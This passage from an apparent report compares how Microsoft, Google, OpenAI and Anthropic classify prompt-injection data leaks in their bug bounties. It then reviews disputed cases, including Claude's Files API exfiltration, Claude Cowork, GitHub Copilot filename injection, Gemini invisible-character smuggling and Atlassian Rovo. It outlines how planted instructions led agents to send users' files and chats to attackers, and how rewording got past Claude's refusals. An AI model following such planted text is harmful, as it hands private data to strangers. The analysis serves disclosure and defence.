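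People who write CVE records don't always follow the guidance closely. The GitLab record lists CWE-1427, although the attacker aimed to extract somebody else's private issue. Amazon assigned the Kiro Web flaw both CWE-1427 and the entry for operating-system command injection. An IBM record from December 2026 also cites CWE-1427, for a flaw in the IBM i operating system. Its description attributes the flaw to an unqualified library call, which has no apparent connection with language models. Anyone who counts prompt injection flaws by this label will include some that don't belong, and will miss leaks such as EchoLeak if the record names only a more general injection weakness.

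## What do vendors' bug-reporting rules accept?

Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all pay for reports of prompt injections that send a user's private data to an attacker. Microsoft classes such a leak as a security vulnerability, Google covers it in a programme for both security and abuse, and OpenAI lists it in a safety programme. Anthropic's rules don't mention prompt injection, so whether it accepts a report could depend on whether it blames its software or its model's response.

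All four companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports of flaws within a published scope. Microsoft has a general classification of vulnerabilities in AI systems, and its *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in April 2026, sets the payments for the consumer version of Copilot. Google opened its AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025, and SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* gives the amounts at launch. Kotheimer and Di Bartolo summarised what Google's programme covers in *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, at the DEF CON 34 hacking conference in 2026. OpenAI announced its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026, and SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports the payments. Anthropic's bounty policy dates from 7 May 2026.

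| Vendor | Programme for an injection-driven leak | Proof required | Main exclusions | Payment | Source of the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Copilot Bounty Program (consumer Copilot) | Works on the current version and has a security impact on somebody other than the attacker | Injection that affects only the attacker; system-prompt extraction; content issues | $250 to $8,000 as "inference manipulation"; $500 to $12,000 as "information disclosure" | Microsoft |
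| Google | AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Sensitive data leaves without the user's approval | Jailbreaks and other content issues | Up to $15,000 for flagship and standard products and $10,000 for others, before any bonus | SecurityWeek; Kotheimer and Di Bartolo |
| OpenAI | Safety Bug Bounty, from which staff may move a report to the Security Bug Bounty | Works at least 50% of the time | Jailbreaks; content-policy bypasses with no demonstrable impact | Up to $7,500 at launch | OpenAI; SecurityWeek |
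| Anthropic | Public bug bounty, if the leak counts as a flaw in "infrastructure and code" | Working proof of concept with reproducible steps | Issues with model content and responses, including jailbreaks | No general scale in the policy | Anthropic |

### Microsoft: injection with a security impact

Microsoft defines prompt injection as the ability to insert instructions that make a model produce unintended output with "a specific security impact". Its listed impacts include taking another user's data and performing privileged actions on that user's behalf, and it rates both as more severe if the victim doesn't have to click anything. Microsoft applies the same test to bounties, so it pays nothing to a researcher who only manipulates their own session.

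Microsoft assesses harmful content separately from security flaws. Its list of content issues includes hate speech, election misinformation and information about chemical weapons that is hard to find elsewhere. Staff decide whether a report is in scope for investigation, but they don't assign a severity. They consider how detailed the model's response was, whether the information was already available, and how the user interacted with the model. Researchers report content issues and security flaws through the same portal, but they mark content reports as "AI derived harm" and receive no bounty for them.

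Microsoft does not classify getting a model to reveal its system prompt as a vulnerability. In 2023, Google accepted such reports only if the prompt contained sensitive information. Google's rule is closer to the CVE rules, under which a flaw needs a security impact. Under Microsoft's rule, a researcher who found a password in a system prompt would presumably have to report the exposed password as a different type of flaw.

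Microsoft also tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's model directly to OpenAI, but OpenAI's safety programme is for OpenAI's own products. If Microsoft blamed a Copilot leak on the model, the report might fit neither programme. A researcher would still have good grounds for reporting the leak as a flaw in Copilot, because Microsoft's scope includes Copilot's third-party components and Microsoft classifies such leaks by what happens to the other user's data.

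The consumer bounty doesn't cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace product in the EchoLeak case. Microsoft ran a separate bounty for that product from 17 February to 18 March 2026, open only to participants in its Zero Day Quest hacking event. Reports outside a particular programme may still qualify for Microsoft's standard awards. So Microsoft can classify a leak as a vulnerability even when no dedicated bounty is open for the affected product.

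### Did Google exclude prompt injection?

When Google announced its AI bug bounty programme, SecurityWeek reported that the programme excluded prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues. The same article listed leaks of sensitive information among the attacks Google would pay for. The article didn't make clear whether a prompt injection that leaked someone's email would qualify.

Google's own descriptions show that SecurityWeek's sentence was too broad. In Google's announcement, *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) direct "content-based safety concerns" to the feedback buttons inside each product and don't list prompt injection as an exclusion. Kotheimer and Di Bartolo, who work at Google, say the programme covers data exfiltration and "rogue actions" caused by indirect prompt injection. Google therefore pays for reports of injections that harm a victim,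 but not for reports of injections that only change what the model writes.

Google drew this distinction before the programme began. Its 2023 rules accepted prompt injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account or assets, as well as injections into tools whose responses drive decisions that directly affect users. The rules excluded forbidden or false content produced in one's own session.

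Google used to handle many AI reports as "abuse risks". Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when somebody uses it in an unexpected way. Unlike a security vulnerability, which needs a fix, an abuse risk is often part of a feature that Google wants to keep and has to protect. An assistant's ability to read incoming mail could be such a feature.

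Whether Google classes a leak as an abuse issue or a security issue no longer affects the reporter's payment much. Google moved AI-related abuse issues into the new programme, where a single panel reviews each report and, according to SecurityWeek, pays the highest reward available across the abuse and security tables. The largest base reward is $20,000, for attacks that modify a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Search or the Gemini app. Bonuses can raise that to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

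### OpenAI: a leak in the safety programme

OpenAI created its safety programme for problems that pose a real risk of abuse or harm "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". The first item on its list is third-party prompt injection and data exfiltration, which OpenAI describes as attacker text that reliably hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or take a harmful action. Such a leak is a security vulnerability by the CVE definition, though OpenAI lists it in a programme for issues that need not be one.

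Staff from both the safety and security bounties sort the reports, and they may move a report between programmes depending on its scope and which team owns the problem. The announcement would support putting a mail leak in either programme. OpenAI also tells researchers to use the security bounty for issues that let users reach data "beyond authorized permissions". A stranger who gets a copy of someone's mail has arguably done this, but the agent that opened the mailbox had permission to do so, and the stranger may not have an OpenAI account.

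Researchers have a reason to care which team receives their report, because the choice could affect the reward. At launch, safety reports earned up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek, and only if the issue was high-severity and the report clearly recommended ways to mitigate it. In November 2026 OpenAI raised the top payment in its bug bounty programme to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*), though an ordinary injection leak would be unlikely to earn anything near that.

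The safety programme covers a broad range of products. SecurityWeek lists the Atlas browser, the Codex programming tool and the connectors that link ChatGPT to outside services. The programme also covers flaws in integrations that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Researchers who test these integrations must also comply with the connected service's terms.

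### Anthropic: infrastructure, code and responses

Anthropic's bug bounty covers vulnerabilities in "our infrastructure and code" but excludes issues related to "model content and responses". Researchers can email those to a separate address for model safety.

An injection leak can involve both the model's response and the application's code. Suppose Claude reads a hostile web page and responds with an image address that contains the user's private data, and the application's code then loads the image. Anthropic's three examples of excluded issues are jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, none of which normally gives an outsider someone else's data. That suggests the exclusion is about objectionable or false text, and that a leak belongs in the bounty. But the exclusion isn't limited to those examples, so an employee who saw the leak mainly as a bad response could close the report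 without contradicting the policy.

Anthropic's wording has improved for researchers. Its earlier disclosure policy (Anthropic, 2026) excluded "content issues with model prompts and responses" and adversarial testing of its models. The second exclusion could have covered much of the research on injection. Anthropic closed the old programme on 7 May 2026 and directed researchers to the bounty, whose policy has no general exclusion for adversarial testing. Anthropic could remove the remaining doubt by adding a sentence like the one in Google's poster, which accepts exfiltration caused by indirect injection.

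Other rules divide responsibility between Anthropic and the user. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a mode that accepts file edits automatically, and other software on the machine may then run the edited files. Anthropic holds the user who turns the mode on responsible for this and doesn't consider it a vulnerability. It accepts reports of ways to bypass Claude Code's request for permission to run commands, but warns that it is working on a broad fix and will probably close such reports as duplicates if the fix would cover them.

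If a report leads only to a new warning in the documentation, Anthropic may pay $100. Microsoft's 2026 event for Microsoft 365 Copilot excluded flaws of that kind. In both cases, payment depends partly on how the vendor chooses to respond, which the researcher can't know when submitting the report.

Anthropic also runs a *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which researchers must apply to join. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. The public bounty is less restrictive. Researchers agree on the timing of disclosure with Anthropic and wait for its written confirmation before they publish.

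### Proof and the 50% rule

Bounty staff have to decide how to handle reports of prompt injections that may work one day and fail the next, whereas a conventional web flaw usually works every time the researcher repeats the same steps. Google received more than 140 reports in the first year after it began paying for reports of flaws in its generative AI products, according to *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024). About one in six led a product team to make a change, similar to the rate across Google's bounties. Google paid just over $50,000 for the reports.

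Brown and Jaycox explain that Google's staff sometimes couldn't reproduce a problem even from a well-written report with a clear video. Closely related models respond differently, and further training can make a problem disappear and later return. When an attack fails in their tests, staff don't know whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works about once in a hundred attempts and they should keep trying.

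OpenAI requires third-party injections to work at least 50% of the time. The rule gives staff a reasonable chance of seeing the attack within a few attempts and gives researchers a target. It also excludes an attack that works 30% of the time, however much data it takes, though that rate may be enough for an attacker who can send several emails. Microsoft requires the flaw to be reproducible on the latest version of the product and asks for a conversation identifier so that staff can look up the conversation. Anthropic requires a working proof of concept and enough detail to reproduce the issue. Neither Microsoft nor Anthropic sets a minimum success rate.

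Requiring a working attack filters out reports that show only that a model followed an odd instruction. It also forces researchers to build something close to a real theft while obeying rules against touching other people's data. Anthropic, for example, forbids attacks on accounts the researcher doesn't own. In practice, researchers send the hostile email to a second account of their own.

### Why vendors keep content issues out

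Google told researchers that it doesn't consider a bounty "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Part of the reason, Kotsovinos and Flynn explain, is that the feedback buttons in each product record the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the model's behaviour. Those teams then address it through training that affects the whole model, where each report is one example among many.

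Brown and Jaycox had given three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who attempts it, so its impact on users is hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but staff can't easily tell whether two differently worded jailbreaks are the same one. Any model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, and preventing them all may be impossible.

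In 2023, OpenAI similarly described model safety issues on its bounty page, as quoted by TechTarget, as "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It asked people to report these issues through a form so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model.

These are good reasons to keep most jailbreaks out of an open bounty, but they are much weaker reasons to exclude leaks. A leak harms someone outside the attacker's session, and the stolen data is evidence of the harm. Duplicate reports are a problem for injection too, but staff can sort leaks by the route the data took, as Thacker suggests. Two reports about the same image loader are then duplicates even if their wording is completely different. A vendor can also close a route without solving injection in general.

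Vendors still see some use in bounties for content. OpenAI runs occasional private bounties for specific harms, such as getting ChatGPT Agent to help with biological weapons. Anthropic's programme is invitation-only, and Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks. Each of these limits who takes part or what they look for, which makes duplicates and trivial reports easier to manage. Google's objection therefore seems to be to paying any member of the public for any objectionable output.

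### Does the label or the impact decide?

Microsoft and Google decide whether an injection report qualifies based on its demonstrated impact on another user. They don't reject a leak because a model was involved, or pay for a model's misbehaviour just because the researcher calls it prompt injection. OpenAI also requires harm to a victim, but it considers the attack's success rate too, and uses the security or safety label to choose the programme. Anthropic's rules are the only ones of the four that, as written, would let that label decide whether a report is accepted.

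How a flaw is labeled still affects what Microsoft pays. For consumer Copilot, it pays up to $8,000 for inference manipulation, the category that includes prompt injection, and up to $12,000 for information disclosure. Server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a company's server to fetch an address the attacker chooses, can earn up to $20,000. If a report qualifies in more than one category, Microsoft pays only the highest award. A leak that ends with a relay like the one in EchoLeak might therefore earn more for the relay than for the injection that started it, so researchers benefit from documenting every step.

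Anthropic pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities that share an underlying issue. If its staff regard the model's obedience to planted text as the underlying issue, a leak through an image and a leak through an outgoing email would together earn one payment. If they regard the two routes as separate issues, each leak would earn its own payment. The amount paid could therefore depend on the question Miessler and Thacker disagree about, which is what to call the flaw.

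All four vendors keep some discretion over rewards, so their rules don't fully predict what happens to a report. For example, Microsoft may decline to pay for a type of flaw if it is already investigating "broad mitigations" for it. Every vendor is working on prompt injection in general, so a strict reading of that clause could exclude nearly any injection report. However, Microsoft's payment table shows that it expects to reward some.

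### The other vendors

The four companies are unusually explicit. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI vendors from nine lists of AI products by the market research firm Gartner. They searched each company's website, bounty platforms and the wider web for a way to report flaws, and collected 168 policies. Two of the researchers independently coded a sample of the AI-related passages and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement).

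The study found no reporting channel at 96 vendors (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI-related vulnerabilities in their policies. Companies that provide models did best, with about half mentioning AI vulnerabilities and only 8% having no channel. Among companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no channel.

Piao and colleagues report that prompt injection was in scope in 10 of the 14 cases where a policy mentioned it (71%), and jailbreaking in 3 of 11 (27%). These figures describe only the few vendors that had addressed the question in writing, and one vendor changing its policy would move the first figure by seven percentage points. At most, they support the conclusion that vendors who mention both tend to treat injection more favourably.

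The study also found that when policies described a flaw by the security property it broke, vendors accepted it about 90% of the time. They accepted all nine mentions of data access and all eight of authorisation, but some excluded flaws in system integrity, the supply chain or resource consumption. They accepted prompt injection, which names a technique, less often. This fits the idea that vendors decide by a flaw's impact, but not perfectly, because "data leakage" also names a harm and was in scope in four cases and out of scope in two.

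Piao and colleagues also counted the reasons vendors gave for excluding AI issues. The most common were a lack of demonstrable impact (eight instances) and the view that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Five instances concerned reproducibility, and in four the vendor accepted the risk as low. Vendors gave OpenAI's reason, that the flaw was impossible to patch, only twice. A working demonstration of a leak would answer the objection about impact and often the one about reproducibility.

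The study sorts vendors into three postures:

- **Proactive (46 vendors).** Nine of these actively encourage AI reports, with explanations and often a separate track. Another 29 add AI products or attack types to their existing lists without much explanation. The remaining eight send AI issues to another channel, such as a safety email address, and pay nothing for them.
- **Silent (115 vendors).** These have a way to report flaws but haven't updated their policies to address AI. For 49 of them, the platform that hosts the policy has its own categories for AI flaws, so a researcher can select one without knowing whether the vendor will accept it.
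- **Restrictive (103 vendors).** Besides the 96 with no channel, seven explicitly refuse AI reports.

A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities may still fix them. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had such a policy but had patched an injection that let an attacker run code. Piao and colleagues think most vendors with such policies haven't yet considered whether to cover AI vulnerabilities. They argue that a vendor should pay to fix a flaw that leaks sensitive user data, whether the cause is SQL injection or prompt injection.

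The study's longitudinal data end in August 2025, before Google's new programme, OpenAI's safety bounty and Anthropic's current policy. All three changes concern model providers, which were already the most likely to address AI flaws. The silent group included many of the companies that build products on other firms' models, and their software controls which mailbox an assistant can open and where its output can go.

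## What happened to the reports whose classification was disputed?

In October 2025, Anthropic closed a report of a working data leak as a model safety issue, then reversed the decision five days later. Microsoft rejected four reports about Copilot in January 2026, in line with its own rules. Other rejections are harder to judge because the vendor blamed the problem on something the user did. Atlassian made no decision on one report about its assistant.

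### A leak through Anthropic's own address

By October 2025 Anthropic had allowed Claude's code interpreter, a sandbox where Claude writes and runs programs, to make network requests. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* reported that network access was on by default on certain plans. The default setting, "Package managers only", limited requests to a short list of sites, mostly ones that programmers download code from. Johann Rehberger noticed that the first site on the list was api.anthropic.com, the address through which other software uses Claude.

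Anthropic's customers can upload files to that address through a service called the Files API. Each upload includes a key, and the file goes to the account that the key belongs to. Rehberger described on Embrace The Red how an attacker could exploit this by planting instructions in a document. When the user asks Claude to summarise the document, Claude follows the instructions. It looks up the user's last conversation, saves it as a file in the sandbox, and runs a short program that uploads the file with the attacker's key. The attacker then opens the file in their own account. Each upload could hold up to 30 megabytes, and the attacker could make several.

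Rehberger's attack worked the first time, but Claude then refused it for a long while, apparently because a readable key inside a document looked suspicious. He got the attack working again by mixing harmless code in with the hostile code.

Rehberger reported the leak on 25 October through HackerOne, a platform that handles bug reports for companies. An hour later he received a reply that the issue was "explicitly out of scope" because it was a model safety issue. Rehberger thought the flaw was in the default network setting, and published his findings. On 30 October he added that Anthropic had confirmed that such leaks were in scope and that it should not have closed the report, which he attributed to a "process hiccup". According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic contacted him after he published. Publicity may have helped, though neither Rehberger nor SecurityWeek reports that it did.

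The mistake may have happened because Anthropic's earlier disclosure policy excluded content issues. The attack starts when a model obeys a bad prompt. A network rule then lets one customer's private file into another customer's account, which a reviewer who stopped at the prompt would have missed.

Rehberger suggested that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. The existing rule checked where a request was going. His rule would also check whose key the request carried, which is possible because the application already has a record of who is logged in. An upload with the attacker's key would fail even if Claude followed the planted instructions. Anthropic wouldn't have to retrain the model, recognise hostile text or guess anyone's intentions. The main drawback is that users couldn't reach a second Anthropic account from inside the sandbox.

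The fix would close only this route. Rehberger warned that other sites on the default list might allow similar attacks.

### The same route in Claude Cowork

In January 2026, about eleven weeks after Rehberger's report, Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Cowork, an assistant that works on files in a folder on the user's computer. Two days later the security company PromptArmor showed in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the same route worked in Cowork. In the demonstration, the user connected a folder of confidential property records and uploaded a Word document disguised as a "Skill", a reusable set of instructions for Claude. The document contained instructions, in text too small and pale to see, for Claude to upload the largest file available using the attacker's key. The stolen file contained financial figures and parts of people's Social Security numbers, and Cowork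 never asked the user to approve anything.

Cowork ran its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the real one, and allowed outgoing traffic only to listed domains. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that this list was meant to protect users from this kind of leak.

PromptArmor ran its main demonstration on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a second test, a malicious guide for software developers made Opus 4.5 send out customer records by the same route, even though Opus was known to resist injections better. The tests show that data could still leak by this route with the stronger model, but not how much protection that model offered, because PromptArmor gives no success rate for either one.

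PromptArmor complained that Anthropic had acknowledged the problem Rehberger found but had not fixed it. In the meantime, Anthropic relied on warnings. In its documentation for the code interpreter, it told users that someone could trick Claude into sending their data to third parties, and that they should watch Claude and stop it if it did anything unexpected. It also asked them to report problems with the thumbs-down button, which is better suited to reporting bad answers than data theft. Anthropic encouraged people to use Cowork to organise their desktops, but advised them not to give it access to sensitive local files.

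Willison objected that it was unfair to expect non-programmers to spot "suspicious actions". *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) quotes Margaret Cunningham of the security firm Darktrace, who said that technically skilled users know how to isolate an agent or avoid a risky connector, but Cowork is aimed at people who usually don't. Another weakness of the code interpreter's warning was that the "Package managers only" setting sounds safe, and Rehberger feared that users would assume it was.

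Apostol reported on 16 January that Anthropic planned to update Cowork's virtual machine and the way it interacted with the API. Anthropic later described the repair, which closely resembles what Rehberger had proposed, in *How we contain Claude across products*. A proxy inside the virtual machine now intercepts all traffic to Anthropic's API. It passes only requests that carry the session token Anthropic issued to that machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would cause a server to fetch an outside address.

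Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because the origin of a request can be identified only there. On Anthropic's servers, a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other customer's software. Anthropic also no longer treats a list of permitted domains as a list of safe destinations. By permitting its own address, it had also permitted everything that anyone can do there, including uploads to a stranger's account.

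Anthropic's classification changed too. *How we contain Claude across products* puts prompt injection under external attackers and model misbehaviour in a separate category. It also says that the model layer "couldn't help" in this incident because there was nothing anomalous for it to catch. That slightly overstates the case, since Claude had refused many of Rehberger's attempts. But Rehberger only had to keep rewording the attack until it worked, while the proxy rejects the attacker's key however the attacker words the instructions. Anthropic describes this fix for Cowork but doesn't mention whether the code interpreter in its chat product received the same check.

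### "No boundary crossed": four reports about Copilot

The security engineer John Russell reported four problems in Microsoft Copilot, and Microsoft closed all four reports. The security company TecnetOne describes the problems as direct and indirect prompt injections that revealed the system prompt, a way around file upload limits, and a way to run commands inside Copilot's isolated Linux environment. The upload problem drew the most attention because Copilot refuses certain file types, but a user could encode a forbidden file as text, upload the text, and have Copilot decode it.

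According to TecnetOne, Microsoft said the reports did not meet its published criteria for vulnerabilities because the behaviour crossed no defined security boundary, affected only the user's own session, and gave nobody unauthorised data or extra privileges.

The refusal fits Microsoft's bounty page, which excludes system-prompt leaks and injections that affect only the attacker. The upload trick got past a filter, but the file and session belonged to the person who used it. Running commands in an isolated environment is a problem if they can escape it or reach another customer's data, and the accounts of Russell's report describe neither.

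The indirect injection is the closest of the four to a leak, because an outsider could have written the text. But the text would make Copilot reveal its instructions to the person reading the document, and the outsider would learn nothing without another way to get the answer.

Russell's best argument was that he had tried the same methods on Claude, which refused them all, according to the security blog HackingPassion. That is a fair answer to the claim that these problems are unavoidable in language models, and it suggests that Microsoft could check its inputs better. But Microsoft judges reports by whether somebody else comes to harm, and a competitor's stricter behaviour doesn't affect that.

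Microsoft responded differently when an attack harmed somebody else. In the same month it fixed a Copilot flaw that the security firm Varonis had found, described in Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026). When a victim clicked one link, the attack stole their name, location and details from their chat history, and the theft continued after they closed the chat. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* covers another Varonis finding from 2026, in which malicious links and instructions stored in Copilot's memory led to a leak. Microsoft patched this flaw, CVE-2026-24301, on its servers.

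### A malicious file name and Workspace Trust

The security company Tenable found that an attacker could give instructions to GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, through the name of a file, because the assistant added the names of files in the open folder to the user's prompt. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes how a name phrased as a request could get the assistant to open the file and follow further instructions inside to run a set-up script. The script sent a file from the user's computer to an outside website. The user only had to open the folder and send the assistant any message, even a greeting, though the attack did not work every time.

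Tenable first had trouble finding someone to receive the report. It contacted GitHub on 9 July 2025, but GitHub required submissions through HackerOne, which Tenable said it couldn't use. On 6 August Tenable noticed that the project's newly public source code directed reports to Microsoft, and it submitted the finding there. That month Microsoft asked for screenshots or video, but Tenable didn't see the request until September. On 3 October Microsoft replied that the finding was not a security vulnerability. Tenable reproduced the attack again on 20 October, and Microsoft passed the information to its engineers two days later. In its advisory, Tenable rates the problem as medium severity and says no fix will be released.

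Microsoft based its position on Workspace Trust, a Visual Studio Code editor feature that asks users whether they trust a folder and limits what the editor will do with the folder's contents if they don't. Microsoft said the behaviour matched the feature's intended design. A good argument for this position is that a developer who trusts a hostile project and runs its set-up script can lose data without any AI, so the assistant gives the attacker little that they didn't already have.

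The argument is weaker for a variant Tenable also tried, which used no script. The planted text asked the assistant to request a web page and add some data to the address. That text would be harmless in a trusted folder if no assistant read it, so the danger comes from the assistant. A developer who trusts a folder has agreed to work with its code, but it is a stretch to read this as agreement that any sentence in the folder may direct the assistant.

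Tenable concedes that some of the actions needed the user's approval, but warns that people may approve them quickly without understanding them. Anthropic reports that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and attributes this to fatigue. The approval rate alone can't prove that, since most of the requests were probably harmless, but it does suggest that an approval prompt would stop few attacks that look like routine work.

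A trust prompt also doesn't protect users if a project's files can trigger commands before the user answers it. Anthropic received three reports of this kind about Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026. In one, Claude Code read a project's settings before asking whether to trust the folder, so a developer who downloaded the project to review it could set off a command that an attacker had put in those settings. Anthropic fixed all three by making the software wait for the answer. Tenable doesn't claim that its attack ran before the user answered the prompt, so this objection doesn't undermine Microsoft's defence.

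Microsoft's refusal fits its rules only in part. Those rules exclude injections that affect only the attacker, but Tenable's demonstration moved a file from a victim's machine to an outside site. The refusal therefore depends on how much a user agrees to by trusting a folder. GitHub has a similar standard, though it doesn't cover this extension because Microsoft owns it. GitHub rejects reports that only show untrusted content influencing Copilot's output, but may accept those that demonstrate exposed data or an unauthorised action.

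### Invisible characters in Gemini

Viktor Markopoulos, a researcher at the security company FireTail, reported to Google in September 2025 that outsiders could hide instructions to its Gemini assistant in emails and calendar invitations. According to Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini*, Google dismissed the report as social engineering, meaning that the attack relies on deceiving a person, not on a technical flaw. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* adds that Google considers the end user responsible.

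The technique, called ASCII smuggling, uses Unicode characters that most screens don't display but a model can still read as letters. In a test described by Cyber Security News, the visible prompt asked Gemini for five random words, but hidden text made it print "FireTail" instead. Gemini's software had not removed the invisible characters before passing the text to the model.

*ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by Markopoulos (who writes as vict0ni), applies the technique to calendar invitations. The victim sees an ordinary title such as "Meeting", while Gemini also reads the hidden text. Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini* reports that this text could change the organiser's details or add links and descriptions the user had never seen. Gemini could then pass on false information or direct the user to a malicious website.

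These examples mislead the user but don't send private data anywhere. An outsider could already put an invitation in someone's calendar, so the hidden text mainly changed what Gemini said about the invitation, not the victim's account or assets. Markopoulos could cite Google's 2023 clause on tools that drive users' decisions, but a calendar summary only loosely fits it. The refusal is therefore defensible under Google's rules, though it would not be if the same hidden text made Gemini send someone's mail to a stranger.

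Google's stated reason is less convincing than its rules. People can learn to distrust a strange email, but not to notice invisible characters. In these examples, a summary from Google's own assistant misleads the user, who has every reason to think it describes the invitation on the screen.

Other companies' products also show that language models can avoid this problem. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports that DeepSeek and Grok were also affected, but ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the attack. An application can delete the characters before the text reaches the model, though the filter would need an exception for a few flag emojis that use them.

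Microsoft had dealt with invisible characters in Copilot a year earlier. Rehberger's 2024 attack, described in Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, used them to hide stolen data inside a link. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* (2024) records that Microsoft patched the flaws without disclosing how. The comparison with Gemini isn't exact, because Rehberger demonstrated data theft.

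### Two reports about Atlassian Rovo

In August 2026, two security companies disclosed data leaks in Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant, but only one could report a fix. Rovo works across Atlassian's products, including Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which stores documents.

In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a user uploads a document containing hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise Jira tickets. Rovo adds the contents of tickets and documents to the attacker's web address, then opens the address with its own page-retrieval tool. The attacker reads the data in the website's logs. If the user reopens the chat later, it shows the suggested ticket changes but no trace of the theft.

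An administrator can't prevent this by turning off web search for the whole organisation, because that setting leaves the page-retrieval tool enabled. Rovo also displays images from addresses that the model writes, which gives an attacker a second way to extract data.

PromptArmor calls the attack "zero-click", although in its demonstration the victim uploads the malicious file. PromptArmor says the instructions could also arrive in a support ticket that Rovo retrieves on its own, which would fit the term better.

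PromptArmor reported the flaws on 23 May. Atlassian thanked it and assigned a case number, but sent nothing more in over two months despite several follow-ups. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published, so Atlassian's customers were as exposed as if it had refused to fix the flaws. Atlassian never called the leak a model safety failure or gave any other reason for leaving it open, so there is no refusal to compare with its rules.

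Varonis found the other attack, RovoBlast. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* that a link to Rovo could carry text that appeared in the chat as though the user had entered it. One click started a session with the attacker's instructions, and Rovo showed no warning. Rovo's research agent, which can browse the open web, then sent company data outside the organization. Varonis had used the same kind of link against Copilot, exploiting the flaw that Microsoft fixed in January.

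Atlassian fixed RovoBlast, but Mascellino doesn't describe the fix. Atlassian may have changed only how Rovo handles links. That would have stopped the Varonis attack at its first step without affecting PromptArmor's, which starts with a document. Both attacks sent company data out through Rovo's own web access, so limiting where Rovo could send data might have helped against both.

### Sorting the grounds

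| Report | Ground given | Fit with the vendor's own rules | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's code interpreter, October 2025 | Model behaviour | Poor; Anthropic withdrew it | Anthropic accepted such reports as in scope |
| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Documented risk, in warnings to users | No formal refusal | Anthropic added a check on the session token |
| Russell's four Copilot reports, January 2026 | No boundary crossed | Good | Microsoft closed them |
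| File name in GitHub Copilot Chat, 2025 | User action: trusting the folder | Partial | No fix announced |
| Invisible characters in Gemini, 2025 | User action: falling for social engineering | Defensible, for a different reason | Google declined to fix it |
| Rovo's page-retrieval tool, August 2026 | None | Nothing to judge | Still vulnerable at publication |
| RovoBlast, August 2026 | None; Atlassian accepted it | Not in dispute | Atlassian fixed it |

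"No boundary crossed" is the most useful of these grounds because a researcher can test it. If Russell had obtained another person's data, he could have refuted Microsoft's reason by showing that data. A researcher can't disprove "model behaviour" in the same way. Rehberger's attack depended on Claude behaving badly, so he could hardly deny that it had, and proving the theft didn't answer the objection.

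The fact that an attack requires some user action is a weak reason on its own to reject a report. The Copilot and Rovo attacks that began with a crafted link both required a click, and Microsoft and Atlassian still fixed them. Whether the user could have understood the risk matters more. A developer who opens an unfamiliar project has some warning that its code may be hostile, but someone who asks Gemini about a meeting has no warning.

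Documentation is also limited, because it can warn users about a risk but can't remove it. Anthropic's warnings left a danger in place until its proxy removed it. A warning also proves that the vendor knew about the risk, which makes it harder to argue that the leak was merely an unexpected response from the model.

### Why the public disputes are a selected sample

These cases can't be used to estimate how often vendors refuse leak reports, because they are only the ones that became public. A researcher whose report is refused has something newsworthy to publish and little reason to wait, so refusals can become public much sooner than repairs. Rehberger published the Claude leak within five days of reporting it. Microsoft accepted his Copilot report in 2024, but gave him permission to publish only about six months after he submitted the full attack.

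Flaws that get fixed also attract less argument. Tenable, whose finding Microsoft rejected, separately reported three flaws in Google's Gemini products, and Google fixed all three. Tenable also found that Google had already restricted the links and images in Gemini's answers to prevent leaks. A reader who knew only about the invisible characters would think worse of Google's record than the evidence supports.

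But the sample may also leave out many refusals. Most early reports to Google about generative AI did not lead to a product change. Many were presumably weak or out of scope, and the people who sent them mostly had no reason to publish them. Some researchers also sign agreements that prevent them from publishing.

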